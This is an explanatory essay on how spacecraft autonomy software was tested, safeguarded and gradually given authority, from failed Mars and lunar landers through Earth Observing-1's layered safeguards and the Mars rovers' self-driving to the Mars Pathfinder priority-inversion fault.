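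The engineers had wrongly assumed that the software would ignore any signal from the unfolding legs. Spaceflight Now reports that Lockheed Martin carried out a full-scale test of the landing gear before launch that could have revealed the mistake, but a design error had left the sensors wrongly wired, so they produced no signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL engineers listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them.

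More simulated landings would not have helped if the simulated legs never gave a false signal. If they had given one as often as real legs do, a handful of runs would have been enough. In tests of a similar lander after the loss, the sensors gave a false signal in four of five leg deployments. At that rate, the chance of five simulated landings without a false signal is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03 percent.

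The board found a similar weakness elsewhere in the mission, where some sequences could handle ordinary random variation but not the much larger deviations that an unmodelled error might cause. The project had used analysis and modelling instead of tests to save money, which the board considered reasonable in general. But the project had relied on some models that nobody had thoroughly validated, such as the model of the landing radar's response to the terrain.

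### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016 and did send data as it descended. ESA's Inspector General chaired the inquiry into its loss. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* follows the inquiry's account step by step:

1. The parachute opened at a height of 12 km, and the lander swung faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure.
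2. The unit reported that it had reached its limit. The guidance software treated the limit as the lander's true turning rate and kept adding it up, although the lander was really swinging back and forth.
3. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation was soon wrong by about 165 degrees, which meant that it had the lander almost upside down.
4. The software used this orientation to convert radar distances into heights, and the result was negative.
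5. At a true height of about 3.7 km, the software released the parachute. It fired the engines for three seconds, when the plan was for about 29, and shut them down. The lander hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

Step 4 calculates the height by multiplying the distance along the radar beam by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. If the beam points straight down and measures 5,000 m, the true height is 5,000 m, but a calculation that uses an angle of 165 degrees gives 5,000 × cos 165° ≈ −4,830 m.

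The engineers had assumed the lander would never turn fast enough to reach the unit's limit, because their parachute model predicted much gentler motion. They therefore did not measure how the unit behaved at its limit, and the guidance software was designed on the assumption that any warning of reaching it would last only 15 milliseconds. The inquiry also found that the statistical simulations had not included worst cases.

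More runs with the same parachute model would almost certainly have missed the failure, since none of them would have come near the limit. SpaceNews quotes ESA as saying that the simulator "clearly reproduced" the sequence of events once engineers gave the simulated control system the false information. A single run with a deliberately excessive turning rate might therefore have exposed the problem in advance.

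The inquiry into Schiaparelli's crash recommended better parachute models, simulations of worst cases and checks that would reject impossible values. Such checks could have saved the lander, because its software calculated that it was hanging upside down from its parachute and then that it was below the ground.

### Two lunar landers

Checks of this kind can also cause a crash, as the Japanese company ispace found in April 2023. Its first lunar lander passed over the rim of a crater on the way to its landing site, and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km. The radar correctly measured a sudden increase in height, but the software filtered out these readings because they differed too much from its own estimate. The lander slowed down as planned for a touchdown while it was still about 5 km up, descended slowly until it ran out of fuel, and fell.

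ispace's software rejected readings that it should have accepted, the opposite of the error Schiaparelli's software had made. The following month, ispace said that it had changed the landing site after the main design review, and that its simulations had not adequately represented the ground along the new approach. The engineers had wrongly assumed that a large jump in the reading meant a faulty sensor. More runs over the same simulated ground would not have revealed the mistake, but a single run over an accurate map of the new approach might have.

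ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025. This time the company attributed the crash to the laser rangefinder, which began to give valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. The engineers had relied on it to work from a greater height. More simulated landings would have revealed the danger only if some had included that delay. Even then, the engineers would have needed to test the instrument at realistic distances and speeds, over ground as dark as the Moon's, to learn how likely the delay was.

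## Onboard safeguards behind the planner on Earth Observing-1

Unlike a lander, which gets only one descent, a satellite in orbit can usually miss a picture and take it another day. The JPL team that wrote the autonomous software for Earth Observing-1 took advantage of this by passing the planner's decisions through other programs that could stop a bad command before it reached the hardware. They added these safeguards because their tests covered only a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

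### One request, from planner to hardware

At 13:40 GMT on 7 May 2004, the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. Within about an hour, software on board had analysed the picture, found increased heat and requested another picture. According to *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006), by 15:03 the planner had dropped a picture of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy, to make room for the new one. A summary of the detection reached the ground at 15:58, and the satellite photographed Erebus again at 20:10. Operators couldn't have reviewed the change before the planner made it, but they had about four hours to cancel it.

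The planner, CASPER, works over tens of minutes and looks ahead across several orbits. It searches its plan for conflicts with its model of the satellite, such as two activities that together need more power than the satellite has. It picks one conflict, tries to remove it by moving, adding or deleting an activity, and repeats this until no conflicts remain. A single picture involves more than 78 activities. Planning one picture takes about eight minutes on the satellite's slow processor (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2005, *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*).

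CASPER passes its activities to SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), an executive that works over several seconds and turns each activity into commands. Before sending a command, SCL checks that the satellite is in the right mode and has enough power and battery charge. After sending it, SCL checks that the command arrived and, after a suitable wait, that it had the expected effect. SCL is therefore partly a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks each action against rules while the system runs, but it isn't fully separate because it also issues the commands it checks.

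CASPER and SCL can catch different problems even when they apply the same rule. CASPER predicts the satellite's future state but is too slow to respond to a reading that changes within seconds. SCL receives new readings four times a second but generally doesn't predict future states, so it might approve a command that uses power the satellite will need an hour later.

SCL's commands then go through a small program called the flight software bridge, which converts them to the form the satellite's older flight software accepts. Operators can order the bridge to block every command from the autonomous software, or to shut down part or all of that software.

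The older flight software, which had controlled the satellite since its launch in 2000, treats commands from SCL exactly like commands from the ground. Its fault protection, the fastest layer of safeguards, can reject a dangerous command from either. It also runs on a different processor from the autonomous software, which uses the data recorder's processor instead of the satellite's main one (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005, *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*).

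### Four safeguards for one hazard

Experts on each of the satellite's subsystems studied the commands that the autonomous software could issue and listed the ways it might damage the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards at four levels and built every one that took a reasonable amount of effort. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, give two examples:

| Level | An instrument stays on too long | Sunlight enters an instrument |
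|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Check the time between each switch-on command and the next switch-off command | Check where the satellite points whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Schedule switching on and switching off as a pair, within the time limit | Schedule turns only while the covers are closed |
| SCL | Time the instrument and switch it off if it reaches the limit | Refuse to start a turn while the covers are open |
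| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Put the satellite into a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

Suppose CASPER schedules Hyperion, with its 19-minute limit, for 12 minutes, but the command to switch it off gets lost. CASPER's plan was correct, so its check of the plan can't help. SCL's timer should switch the instrument off at 19 minutes. If SCL has stalled, as the Remote Agent's executive did, only the flight software is left. (Operations staff can check a sequence only if it exists before it runs, so they can't do this for a plan that CASPER makes between contacts.)

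Hyperion warms up while it is on, and Tran and colleagues explain that fault protection monitors its temperature and shuts it down at a maximum value. This last safeguard is more useful than a third timer would be, because temperature monitoring could still detect overheating if CASPER and SCL both had the wrong time limit, or if 19 minutes was too long, for instance because the instrument had aged. The temperature limit would still have to be right.

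The rules against sun exposure are stricter in the upper layers. CASPER and SCL forbid any turn with the covers open, even one away from the sun, while fault protection acts only when the satellite points near the sun. The modellers reviewed the conditions that trigger fault protection and reasoned that acceptable operations should never meet any of them. If fault protection did trigger, engineers would learn that the upper layers had failed to block an unacceptable operation.

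### Checks copied from the planner

A program generated some of SCL's checks from the constraints in CASPER's model. If the model specified that an activity used a resource, the program wrote a check that enough of that resource was available. It could also write checks on the satellite's state and on the order of activities.

For example, the satellite's recorder could hold at most 63 files. Suppose CASPER expects it to contain 58 files when a recording starts, and the recording will add four, for an acceptable total of 62. If the recorder actually contains 61 files at that moment, the total would be 65, so the generated check prevents the recording. Rechecking is worthwhile because instruments commonly ran several seconds longer than planned and used more of the recorder's memory than CASPER expected.

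Like the simulator in the ground tests, a generated check uses CASPER's own figures, so it can't catch a mistake in them.

A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose one plan in 100 contains a dangerous command, and SCL misses one dangerous command in 100 for unrelated reasons. A dangerous command then gets past both in one plan out of 10,000. Now suppose half of the dangerous commands come from wrong constraints that the generator has copied into SCL. SCL misses all of those, so the rate becomes

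0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00505

or about one plan in 198. The second layer now reduces the danger by only about half, instead of by a factor of 100. Wrong models were the most common cause of anomalies on Earth Observing-1, so shared mistakes of this kind were a realistic concern.

Comparing CASPER's model with the SCL script cannot reveal a mistake that both contain, and a sample of generated code printed by Cichy and colleagues may include one. According to their text and the code's comments, Hyperion's cover must be open while the instrument is calibrated, but both the model and the script require it to be closed. This doesn't show that anything went wrong in flight. The sample may contain a misprint, or the code may be right and the comments wrong. The satellite did make dark calibrations, which record an instrument's output without light and would presumably need a closed cover.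 To find a mistake of this kind, someone would have to compare the code with the instrument's operating procedure. The independent safety monitor that the team used in ground tests could help only if the mistake also broke one of its safety rules.

Generating the checks kept CASPER and SCL from contradicting each other by accident. Sherwood and colleagues go further, saying that one model for both planning and execution would be easier to validate than two. That is probably true, since reviewers would have less to read and no differences to reconcile. But reviewers would also lose a chance to spot a wrong constraint by noticing that two people had written it differently. Copying constraints is easier to justify on a satellite whose fault protection already existed and did not get its limits from CASPER.

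Extra checks can also create a hazard. SCL originally had a much larger set of safety constraints. Sherwood and colleagues report that, with this design, slow telemetry and an overloaded processor delayed urgent commands. Instruments came on late and stayed on too long, which is one of the hazards in the table, although Sherwood and colleagues mention no consequence except extra data. The team had to simplify SCL's model and speed up the code.

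### Four anomalies in flight

Tran and colleagues describe four occasions on which the layers responded to a problem in flight.

On 1 April 2004, the satellite photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and copied part of the picture from the recorder into memory. The copy succeeded, but a bug in how the flight software handled time made SCL treat it as a failure. Two analysis programs were due to use the copy. CASPER had already committed to running the one that identified snow, water, ice and land and couldn't withdraw the request, but SCL blocked it. The other, which detected clouds, was not due for another hour, and CASPER removed it from the plan. Tran and colleagues suggest that SCL should check several records before it treats a step as failed.

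On 15 July 2004, the satellite failed to start sending its pictures to Earth. SCL's model required the radio's voltage and current to be correct before the radio came on, but those readings were valid only once it was on. Tests had missed the mistake because the ground testbed had no radio and always simulated the readings of one that was on. Operators noticed the warnings during the contact and started the transmission by hand. SCL had also prevented the recorder from being erased, because the pictures had not been sent. The team removed the voltage and current check.

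On 31 January 2005, operators made an unscheduled contact and switched the radio on themselves. CASPER's next planned contact was to begin by switching the radio on, which CASPER's model allowed only if the radio was off, so CASPER deleted the contact. The operators later switched the radio off, which removed the conflict, but CASPER did not restore the contact because its start time was too close. The team removed the constraint after deciding that doing so posed no risk to the satellite.

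On 26 February 2005, after a picture of Peru, SCL sent a command to close the cover of the satellite's other main camera. The cover closed, but the processor was so busy that SCL didn't register the change in time, so it sent the command again. SCL had a lower priority than any task in the flight software, which protected the flight software from delays but could leave SCL with outdated information. Tran and colleagues propose using two separate readings of a cover's position, which Hyperion already had. They were still investigating why the processor had been so busy.

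In each of these cases, the safeguards were responding to wrong, outdated or temporary information, and nothing on the satellite had broken. The cases show that the layers could block, cancel or repeat an action as designed, but not how often they would stop a dangerous command. Tran and colleagues say the Alaskan case demonstrated how the layers ensured safety. That seems overstated, since running an analysis program on a missing picture would probably not have harmed the satellite. The refusal to erase the recorder is better evidence, because it saved pictures that had not yet reached Earth.

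The planner's predictions could also cause false alarms even when the rules were correct. Chien and colleagues give the example of a component due to turn on at 10:00. The command has to go out early to allow for delays, so the component may start drawing power before 10:00. CASPER then counts the same use twice, adding the power the component is already drawing to the power it is expected to draw from 10:00. If this appears to cause a shortage later, CASPER may delete other activities before the error disappears at 10:00.

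### Switching the software off

Operators could cut off Earth Observing-1's autonomous software at the bridge, but they had to notice a problem first. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) reports that the control centre was staffed only 12 hours a day. CASPER sent its status in packets of at most 248 bytes, about one a minute, and recorded packets took roughly a day to become available. If CASPER got stuck in a loop, operators could not tell from the packets where in its program the loop was.

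On Deep Space 1, ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable the Remote Agent with one command. A task in the ordinary flight software carried every message between the Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. To shut the Remote Agent down, this task cut off its messages before stopping the program, so the Remote Agent couldn't send commands while it was stopping. Nayak and colleagues say this control was important in convincing the Deep Space 1 project that operators could easily take the spacecraft back.

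The switch also reduced what the team had to show before the flight. Nayak and colleagues reasoned that the Remote Agent could now endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or downlink, or by sending improper commands, so the team focused its safety tests and reviews on those two risks. They didn't have to prove that the executive could never deadlock or that the planner would always find a plan, because either failure would spoil the experiment without harming the spacecraft. The executive did deadlock in May 1999, and the spacecraft was unharmed.

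An off switch can't undo a command that has already taken effect, so the team still needed to check the commands separately. The switch also helps only if something else can take over, as Deep Space 1's ordinary flight software could.

### What the layers left to prove

On Earth Observing-1, the layered safeguards let the testers tolerate many kinds of failure in the autonomous software. They didn't have to prove that CASPER would choose the best pictures, or that the analysis software would never mistake a cloud for ice, because such mistakes would waste a picture or a contact. The testers also didn't have to revalidate the older flight software, which a separate team had tested by conventional methods and which had already flown for several years.

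The developers still had to show that the list of hazards was complete and that the limits were right, especially those CASPER and SCL shared. The remaining risk was acceptable partly because the satellite had already achieved its original goals. Chien and colleagues say this let them take greater risks than they could have with a newly launched spacecraft on its main mission. The managers of a new mission might therefore not have accepted the software with the same safeguards and the same amount of testing.

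## Widening onboard authority in steps

The safeguards on Earth Observing-1 made a bad command less likely to do harm. The team reduced the risk further by handing over control gradually. They let the software make one small decision, compared the result with what they expected, fixed any problems, and then let it make the next. NASA's Mars rover teams have done much the same with several rovers since 2004.

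### From cloud detection to full-time control

| Date | What the software did | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Looked for clouds in a picture | Every command |
| May 2003 | Sent commands along the new path to the flight software | Which commands to send |
| July 2003 | Carried out plans that a planner had made on the ground | Whether to accept the plan |
| October 2003 | Planned and took a calibration image | The goal |
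| January 2004 | Planned and took a picture of the Earth | The target |
| March–April 2004 | Analysed a picture and chose the next target | The possible targets and the rule for choosing |
| From winter 2004–05 | Ran the satellite full time | The goals and any change of orbit |

According to Cichy and colleagues, the software first chose its own follow-up picture in April 2004, but JPL's flight log lists an earlier one on 17 March. That day, the satellite photographed the Great Sand Dunes in Colorado, checked the picture for clouds, and switched its next target to Port-au-Prince.

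About a week before each flight experiment, the team agreed on a scenario and ran it several times on the flight testbed. They recorded how many changes the CASPER planner needed to reach a workable plan, when the SCL executive issued each command, and when each part of the satellite received it. After the flight, they compared these records with those from the flight and investigated every difference. They also restarted the processor with its original software, so the new software's authority ended with the experiment.

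In September 2003, the team had the software send a harmless command to every subsystem. One of the two main cameras rejected its command because part of it was wrong. The ground simulator had accepted the command because it didn't check that part. The mistake did no harm in this test, but it could have lost a picture during a real observation.

The first attempt to photograph a target, on 19 November, failed when the data recorder restarted in the middle of the picture and then lost power. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that the processor had been 80 percent busy in ground tests but was 100 percent busy in flight. As a result, a routine check for memory errors went more than eight seconds without running, which triggered a fault response. The available documentation didn't mention this response, and engineers discovered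 it only by reading the code.

The team had agreed to resume flight tests after three weeks even if they couldn't explain the failure. They would repeat the experiment while the satellite was photographing a ground station, so that they could watch live. This was a reasonable plan because they had run out of ways to learn more on the ground. They found the cause after two and a half weeks, and the next attempt, on 8 January 2004, succeeded.

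Deleting pictures on board is harder to introduce gradually, because nobody can check a picture that no longer exists. For the cloud tests, the team replaced the deletion with a dummy activity. The software decided whether a picture should be deleted, then sent down both the picture and the decision, so people could check its decisions before giving it the power to delete anything.

### How much five successes show

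JPL required five successes in each of four abilities: taking a picture, sending pictures to Earth, deciding which data to keep, and choosing a follow-up target. The software met this requirement on 14 May 2004. Even five successes in five attempts would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 percent (1 − 0.05<sup>1/5</sup>).

The five successes also didn't have to be consecutive. The log lists eight attempts to choose a follow-up target between 17 March and 14 May. Five succeeded, one failed because clouds completely covered the first target, and two failed because of software faults. The experiments were useful for finding faults, but there were too few to measure reliability.

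Most of the evidence about reliability came from routine use. By August 2005, the software had taken about 2,700 more pictures and made about 300 more follow-up choices. According to Chien and colleagues, the team at first monitored every aspect of the software's operation, then monitored it much like a conventional mission, and was moving towards leaving it largely unattended. By then, the satellite's operators were often more willing to use the software aggressively than some of its developers were.

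### Thirteen years of operation

The software ran Earth Observing-1 until 2017. JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* credits it with about three million commands and says that the planning system controlled everything except manoeuvres and orbit burns. JPL's final count lists 67,104 pictures and 1,470 runs of a science scenario, 257 of which found the kind of event the software was looking for. The software therefore mostly planned how and when to take pictures that people or other systems had requested, and much less often decided what was interesting.

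The mission's annual cost fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006. The mission manager credited the software with about $1 million of that reduction. The estimate in JPL's validation report of a $113 million total benefit over five years is much less convincing. Only $5 million comes from lower operating costs. The other $108 million comes from valuing the mission's pictures at what customers paid for them, then assuming that the software made them worth ten times as much.

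JPL bases the tenfold increase on the amount of data the satellite no longer had to send. In its studies of volcanoes, ice and floods, the instruments collected 97,350 megabytes and the software sent down 837, a reduction by a factor of 116. This saved communication time, but it was an equal gain in science only if the unsent data contained nothing anyone would have wanted.

### Driving on Mars

The Spirit and Opportunity rovers landed in January 2004. Their drivers could plan a detailed route only over ground visible in the latest pictures. To go farther in a day, a rover had to decide for itself how to steer.

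The rover's hazard avoidance software used pairs of pictures to work out the shape of the ground, scored each patch for rocks and slopes, compared several short arcs the rover could drive, and chose a safe one that led towards the goal. The rover typically drove for about 10 seconds and then stopped for about 20 to look again, so it averaged around 1 cm per second, a fifth of its top speed. People still chose the goal, and often planned the first part of the drive themselves.

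This software considered only the ground nearby, so a long row of rocks could trap the rover. In 2006, JPL added a planner called Field D*, which used a wider map to search for a complete route to the goal. Engineers tried it on a test rover on Earth and then in five fully autonomous runs by Opportunity, according to *Global Path Planning on Board the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Carsten, Rankin and colleagues, 2007).

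Opportunity didn't use its autonomy much. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that Opportunity's software evaluated a total of 2.4 km in 14 years, about 5 percent of the 45.2 km it drove. Autonomous driving was slow because the rover stopped so often to look, which is probably one reason it was used so little.

The Curiosity rover's team also started small, letting it find its own way over about 10 m of ground they hadn't been able to see beforehand during a 43 m drive on 27 August 2013. The share of its distance driven autonomously stayed low, at about 6.2 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

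Perseverance has a second computer that helps process its pictures, so the rover can plan while driving. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* gives its possible top speed as 120 m per hour, compared with about 20 m per hour for Curiosity. Perseverance's navigation software looks up to 15 m ahead and checks the ground under each wheel. JPL tested the software in simulated rock fields before using it on Mars.

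People still plan Perseverance's general route, except in a test of an AI-planned route that JPL describes in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Engineers also mark areas the rover must stay inside or avoid, according to GPS Daily's *Perseverance rover cleared for long distance Mars exploration*. Within those limits, the rover chooses its own path.

| Rover | Share of distance driven autonomously |
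|---|---|
| Opportunity | about 5% over its whole mission |
| Curiosity | about 6% |
| Perseverance | 88% in its first Martian year, about 90% by its 1,312th Martian day |

For Perseverance's first Martian year, the 88 percent comes to about 15.6 km, more than six times Opportunity's lifetime total. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 m in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, averaging about 94 m per hour. This was its longest single-day drive up to then. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives the previous record as 347.7 m.

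By June 2026, Perseverance had driven 42.2 km, the distance of a marathon. JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026) reports that this took five years and four months of driving, compared with 11 years and two months for Opportunity. Autonomy doesn't account for the whole difference, because Perseverance's mission also involves long drives between sampling sites.

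Perseverance's drive through a field of boulders called Snowdrift Peak allows a more direct estimate of the time saved. The rover drove 759 m to get through it and avoided hazards that didn't show in satellite images. In Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*, Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on the rover's software, says that the crossing took six days of autonomous driving and that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more days. The figure for Curiosity is an expert's estimate, since that rover never drove there.

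### Choosing rocks and scheduling the day

JPL's AEGIS software lets a rover choose a rock and study it immediately after a drive. Scientists would normally have to wait for pictures of the new surroundings, choose a rock and send instructions, which can take a day or more. AEGIS finds rocks in a wide-angle picture, measures properties such as size and brightness, and ranks them by criteria the scientists have set. The rover then points a more precise instrument at the best match.

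JPL first tried AEGIS on Opportunity, where it only had to aim a camera. In March 2010, following instructions to look for large, dark rocks, it selected one from more than 50 in a picture. Tara Estlin, who led its development, said it had found exactly the target the team would have wanted. This agreement with human judgment was encouraging, but it was based on only one picture.

On Curiosity, the AEGIS software aims ChemCam, an instrument that vaporises a tiny spot on a rock with a laser and analyses the light to find out what the rock contains. The science team has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that, over 2.5 km of driving, the software selected the material the scientists most wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent expected without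 intelligent targeting. A wrong choice usually wastes one measurement, a small enough loss that the team could learn the error rate by using the software on Mars.

Perseverance can also reschedule its day. With a fixed schedule, operators have to allow for each activity taking longer than usual, so the rover wastes time and energy waiting when one finishes early. An onboard scheduler can start the next activity sooner or let the rover sleep. People still supply the activities, their priorities, and the limits on time and energy. In 2023, before the scheduler was in routine use, its developers estimated that it could reduce energy use by up to 20 percent.

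### When a good record supports the next step

Earth Observing-1's software had taken about 800 pictures when a new release crashed in early 2005, while the satellite was apparently idle. Chien and colleagues report that the operators were so comfortable with the software that they suggested resuming after two weeks even without an explanation. The team then found that a new feature was writing its results into memory that CASPER was using. Most of the 800 pictures provided no evidence about this fault because they came from releases without the new feature.

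Other faults appeared when the satellite's work changed. On 21 February 2005, two requested pictures overlapped, and CASPER tried to resolve the conflict but left its plan in a state it couldn't correct. It then deleted every later picture, and the mission lost 11. In May, CASPER stopped working, even though it hadn't changed, because a new automatic procedure on the ground deleted a file that CASPER was reading.

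As with simulated landings, more evidence of the same kind doesn't help when conditions change. If a rover has completed 300 drives without an accident, the 95 percent upper bound on its accident rate is about 1 percent, but only for drives like those. Another 300 drives on the same kind of ground wouldn't extend the bound to a kind the rover has never driven on.

Opportunity ran into this problem in April 2005. After safely crossing many sand ripples, it dug itself into one that looked much like the others and took about five weeks to get out. Pictures had shown the shape of the ripple but not how soft the sand was. People had planned that drive, so trusting a safe record too far is a mistake human planners can make too.

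A record can also look better than it should because people have kept the hard cases out of it. Perseverance has driven about 90 percent of its distance autonomously inside boundaries that engineers drew. This is good evidence for continuing with the same kind of boundaries but much weaker evidence for removing them, since the rover has rarely had to handle the ground they exclude.

### Why gradual handover worked here

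Several features of these missions made a gradual handover possible. Each mission had only one or two vehicles, so a new fault could affect at most two before anyone noticed. A rover also moves slowly and can usually stop safely when its software cannot determine how to proceed. Even at 120 m per hour, Perseverance covers only 2 m in a minute.

The teams kept detailed records of what the software did and could withdraw its authority. When CASPER began deleting pictures, operators stopped the autonomous software until they understood the fault. They could do this because the older flight software still accepted commands from the ground.

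The teams also had people who knew how to do the software's job and could judge its choices. This advantage shrinks as the software takes over their work. Operators who no longer write command sequences may gradually lose the ability to spot a bad one, and a smaller staff has less time to check. On Mars, much of Perseverance's value comes from crossing ground that its drivers haven't seen in detail, so they often have no route of their own to compare with the rover's. The drivers can still check whether it arrived safely, but that reveals little about how close it came to an accident.

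A spacecraft can't land on Mars in small steps, because once it enters the atmosphere it has to complete the whole descent. Engineers could have new landing software calculate the spacecraft's position during one landing without steering, then let it steer on the next mission. But each rehearsal would need a spacecraft that was already going to land. Braking into orbit around a planet has the same problem, since a probe that doesn't slow down enough flies past.

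Even on Earth Observing-1, people kept control of orbit burns for as long as the software ran the satellite. A mistaken burn would have used fuel they couldn't replace.

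## Diagnosis and repair after launch: Mars Pathfinder

Engineers can usually change a spacecraft's software by radio, so they may still be able to fix a fault they missed before launch. The team behind Mars Pathfinder, which landed on Mars with the small rover Sojourner on 4 July 1997, relied on this and kept testing the software after launch. A Mars Pathfinder status report, written when the craft was 64 million km from Earth, describes plans to correct bugs in the software for the landing and the surface mission. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that building in the ability to change software in flight was standard procedure, partly because teams can't always finish the software in time for launch.

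About a week after the landing, the lander's computer began resetting itself. The best-known explanation comes from an email by Mike Jones of Microsoft that circulated that December. It summarised a conference talk by Dave Wilner of Wind River, which supplied the operating system. Reeves (1997) corrected the email in *What really happened on Mars?* His account is the better source because he led the team that made the repair, although he was also defending his team's work. He admits that some of the mistakes were his own, because when Wilner asked him about the fault before the talk, he answered without his notes.

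### Dating the resets

Published accounts disagree about when the resets happened. Dr. Dobb's says they began on 27 September 1997, but NASA gives that as the date of Pathfinder's last successful data transmission. The magazine seems to have confused the resets with the end of the mission.

The rover planners' reports are more reliable because they were written at the time. Mishkin's (1997) plan for sol 9, the ninth Martian day of the mission, kept Sojourner in a safe mode with no science so that engineers could diagnose a "lander reset problem". The mission log in NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover* (1997) puts sol 9 on 12 July. The Associated Press's *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* reported a reset early on Monday, 14 July, the second in just over three days, so the first happened on about 10 or 11 July.

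According to Reeves, each reset made the lander postpone the rest of that day's activities until the next day, but it kept all the data it had already collected. The Associated Press also reported that no data was lost, contrary to the popular version of the story, in which each reset lost data.

A JPL spokeswoman compared the problem to asking a personal computer to do too many things at once. Controllers began scheduling activities one after another, which was sensible because the fault appeared only when the computer was busy. But the computer had enough processing time for all its work, and the fault lay in the order in which its tasks got that time.

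### One eighth of a second

Pathfinder's computer exchanged data with devices such as the thrusters, the radar altimeter and the weather instrument over a shared connection called a bus. It did this in cycles of 0.125 seconds:

1. The bus hardware carries out the transfers that the computer set up in the previous cycle.
2. The distribution task wakes and passes the new data to the tasks that need it.
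3. The bus scheduler, another task, wakes, checks that the distribution task has finished, and sets up the next transfers.

Other tasks used the processor in between. The bus scheduler had the highest priority of the spacecraft's own tasks, the landing task came second and the distribution task third. The weather task was near the bottom, below many tasks of medium priority.

Most tasks read the bus data from a shared area of memory that held two copies, so they could use one while the distribution task updated the other. The weather task was an exception and received its data as messages. To wait for a message, it called an operating system function called `select`, which kept a list of the channels on which tasks were waiting. A lock protected that list, and the distribution task needed the same lock to send a message. (In the popular version, the lock protects the bus itself.)

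The drawing below shows a cycle that fails. Each character stands for 5 milliseconds. The exact times are invented, because Reeves's diagram is not to scale.

```
                  0 ms      50          110
Bus scheduler     ......................X
Distribution      ..........#wwwwwwwwwww
Medium tasks      ..########w###########
Weather           ##wwwwwwwwwwwwwwwwwwww

#  running          w  has work to do but can't run
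.  nothing to do    X  resets the computer
```

- At 10 ms, the weather task is about to release the lock when medium-priority tasks displace it.
- At 50 ms, the distribution task displaces them and starts passing on data. At 55 ms, it tries to send the weather task a message and has to wait for the lock.
- The medium-priority tasks resume, so the weather task still can't run and can't release the lock.
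- At 110 ms, the bus scheduler finds that the distribution task hasn't finished, and resets the computer.

This is priority inversion, in which a low-priority task delays a high-priority one because it holds a shared resource and can't get processor time. Unlike the two tasks that stalled the Remote Agent, these tasks were not permanently stuck, because the weather task would have released the lock as soon as the medium-priority tasks paused. A search for deadlocks would therefore have found nothing wrong. The delay was a failure only because the distribution task had a deadline.

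### How priority inheritance removes the fault

With priority inheritance, a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. In the example, the weather task would run at the distribution task's priority from 55 ms, release the lock, and return to its own priority:

```
                  0 ms      50          110
Bus scheduler     ......................#..
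Distribution      ..........#w##...........
Medium tasks      ..########wwww########w##
Weather           ##wwwwwwwww#.............
```

Let L be the processor time that the weather task needs to release the lock, and M the time that medium-priority tasks take before it can run. The distribution task then has to wait for

- L + M without priority inheritance
- L with it

Engineers can examine the few lines of code that determine L, but they can't easily put a limit on M because it depends on whatever else the lander is doing that day. Priority inheritance doesn't prevent deadlocks, though.

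### Reproducing it on the ground

The engineers could not see from Earth which task had been holding the lock. The flight software included a tool that recorded recent events, such as messages, interrupts and calls to `select`, but it produced too much output to send to Earth, so the engineers could use it only in the lab. David Cummings, a JPL software engineer, had built the tool to find a bug in an early version of the operating system.

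Reeves says the team left such tools in the software deliberately, not by luck as had been suggested, because they wanted to fly the same program they had tested. Removing the tool before launch and putting it back for the investigation might have changed the timing enough to hide the fault.

The team ran the same activities as on Mars over and over in the lab. The bus scheduler already contained instructions to stop the recording and print it out when this error occurred, so they didn't have to change anything. The error appeared in less than 18 hours, and Reeves says the cause was then obvious. (Reeves, in *Priority Inversion*, a retelling from 1999, fits the diagnosis and the most likely fix into the same 18 hours.)

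At eight bus cycles per second, 18 hours contain 518,400 cycles. The three days between the first two resets on Mars contain about two million, if the computer ran the whole time. The fault therefore affected only a tiny fraction of cycles, even under the load that caused it. The team could reproduce it because they knew what the lander had been doing and could repeat that activity for hours.

### Changing one setting

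The operating system offered priority inheritance as an option, but Wind River had left it off for `select` to make the function faster. An undocumented setting could turn it on for every lock that `select` created afterwards, but the team had no easy way to change only the lock that had caused the resets.

They therefore had to find out whether the change would slow the computer down, alter how `select` worked, or disturb the rest of the software. Wind River concluded that the slowdown would be small and that `select` would work as before, provided that no more than one task ever waited on the same channel, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL checked the effect on the other locks through analysis and tests and found no harm. The team tested the whole system extensively before sending the change.

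The Pathfinder team had more to gain from a repair than the Deep Space 1 project, which later refused a patch that its team had tested for only one night. The Pathfinder fault had already recurred, each reset could lose most of a day's work, and the lander was safe while the team tested.

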